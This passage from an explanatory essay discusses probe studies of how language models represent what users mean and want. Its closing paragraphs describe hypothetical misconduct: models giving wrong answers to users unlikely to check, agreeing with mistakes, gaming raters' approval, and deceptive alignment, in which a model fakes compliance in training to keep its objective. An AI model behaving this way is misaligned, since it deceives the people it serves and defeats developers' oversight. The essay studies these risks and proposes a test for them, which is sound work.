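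A probe can also be accurate because the text of the conversations reveals the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined a 2024 study whose probes had identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only short fragments of the text scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-play written to reveal those facts, so we can't tell from the probes' scores whether the model represents them.

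Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available room it fills above a simple baseline:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible} - \text{baseline}} .$$

Garg didn't examine Kwon's study, but the formula can be applied to it. For the implied wishes, the baseline scored 65% and the probe scored 87% to 95%. If the best possible score is 100%, the probe achieved between 63% and 86% of the possible improvement over the baseline. For sympathy and solutions, it achieved between 33% and 67%. These figures still favour the view that the models represent implied wishes, although a baseline that accounted for synonyms would probably leave less room for improvement.

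Probes may do worse on real conversations than on templates. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at facts about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what three models had inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Kwon's probe correctly classified 23 freely written messages, such as "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone", but Kwon had written those too.

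Holmov and colleagues also found that changing what a model has inferred about a user's intentions can change whether it agrees to the same request. Like Kwon's steering, this is evidence that such inferences can affect replies. But none of these studies traces a circuit for intent from the user's words to the reply, as Wang and colleagues did for the choice between two names. They mostly identify information inside a model and directions that alter its behaviour, without showing most of the steps in between.

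### Understanding a request and serving it

A model can fail a user by not recovering what they mean, as when it mistakes an offer of help for an insult. It can also recover the meaning but not use it, which is Kwon's explanation for the unwanted feedback. Or it can recover the meaning and use it for an end the user doesn't share, like a salesman who understands why a customer is worried and uses that worry to sell them something they don't need.

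A single reply rarely shows why a model failed to give a user what they wanted. Suppose someone asks for an honest opinion of a weak business plan and the model praises it. The model may have missed that the user wanted criticism. It may have represented that wish, but other mechanisms produced the praise. Or it may have used its representation of the user to predict that praise would get a better rating. Understanding users better would help with the first problem but could make the last one worse.

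According to Choi and colleagues, a model that can tell what a user knows might give wrong answers to people who are unlikely to check, and one that can tell what a user believes might agree with their mistakes. Many developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and a model that infers what a person wants can score higher either by being more helpful or by exploiting what the person can't see. Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether a fully informed user would approve of the model's behaviour. *Language Models Model Us*, an online essay, similarly argues that a convincing lie depends on knowing what the listener already believes.

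This matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because training selects the goal a procedure serves as well as the procedure itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers trained models that search for ways to achieve an objective, and argues that this objective may differ from the one the developers trained them on. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour on every training example, nothing in training separates them, just as no sentence in Wang and colleagues' templates separates "ignore the repeated name" from "ignore the name that came last".

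Two such objectives are "give the right answer" and "give the answer the rater will think is right". They lead to the same behaviour whenever the rater judges correctly. If the rater is wrong about 5 questions in 100, a model that always gives the right answer wins approval on 95 of them, while a model that gives the answer the rater thinks is right wins approval on all 100. Training on those ratings would favour the second objective, and a model would need to understand the rater well to pursue it.

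Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more troubling possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective understands what its developers want and provides it during training to keep them from changing that objective. Such a model could pass every test of whether it understands requests. The studies of user intent don't show that any model is doing this, and they weren't designed to look for it. A more relevant experiment would ask a model the same question for a user who can check the answer and for one who can't. A model whose objective is to answer correctly should be equally accurate for both.
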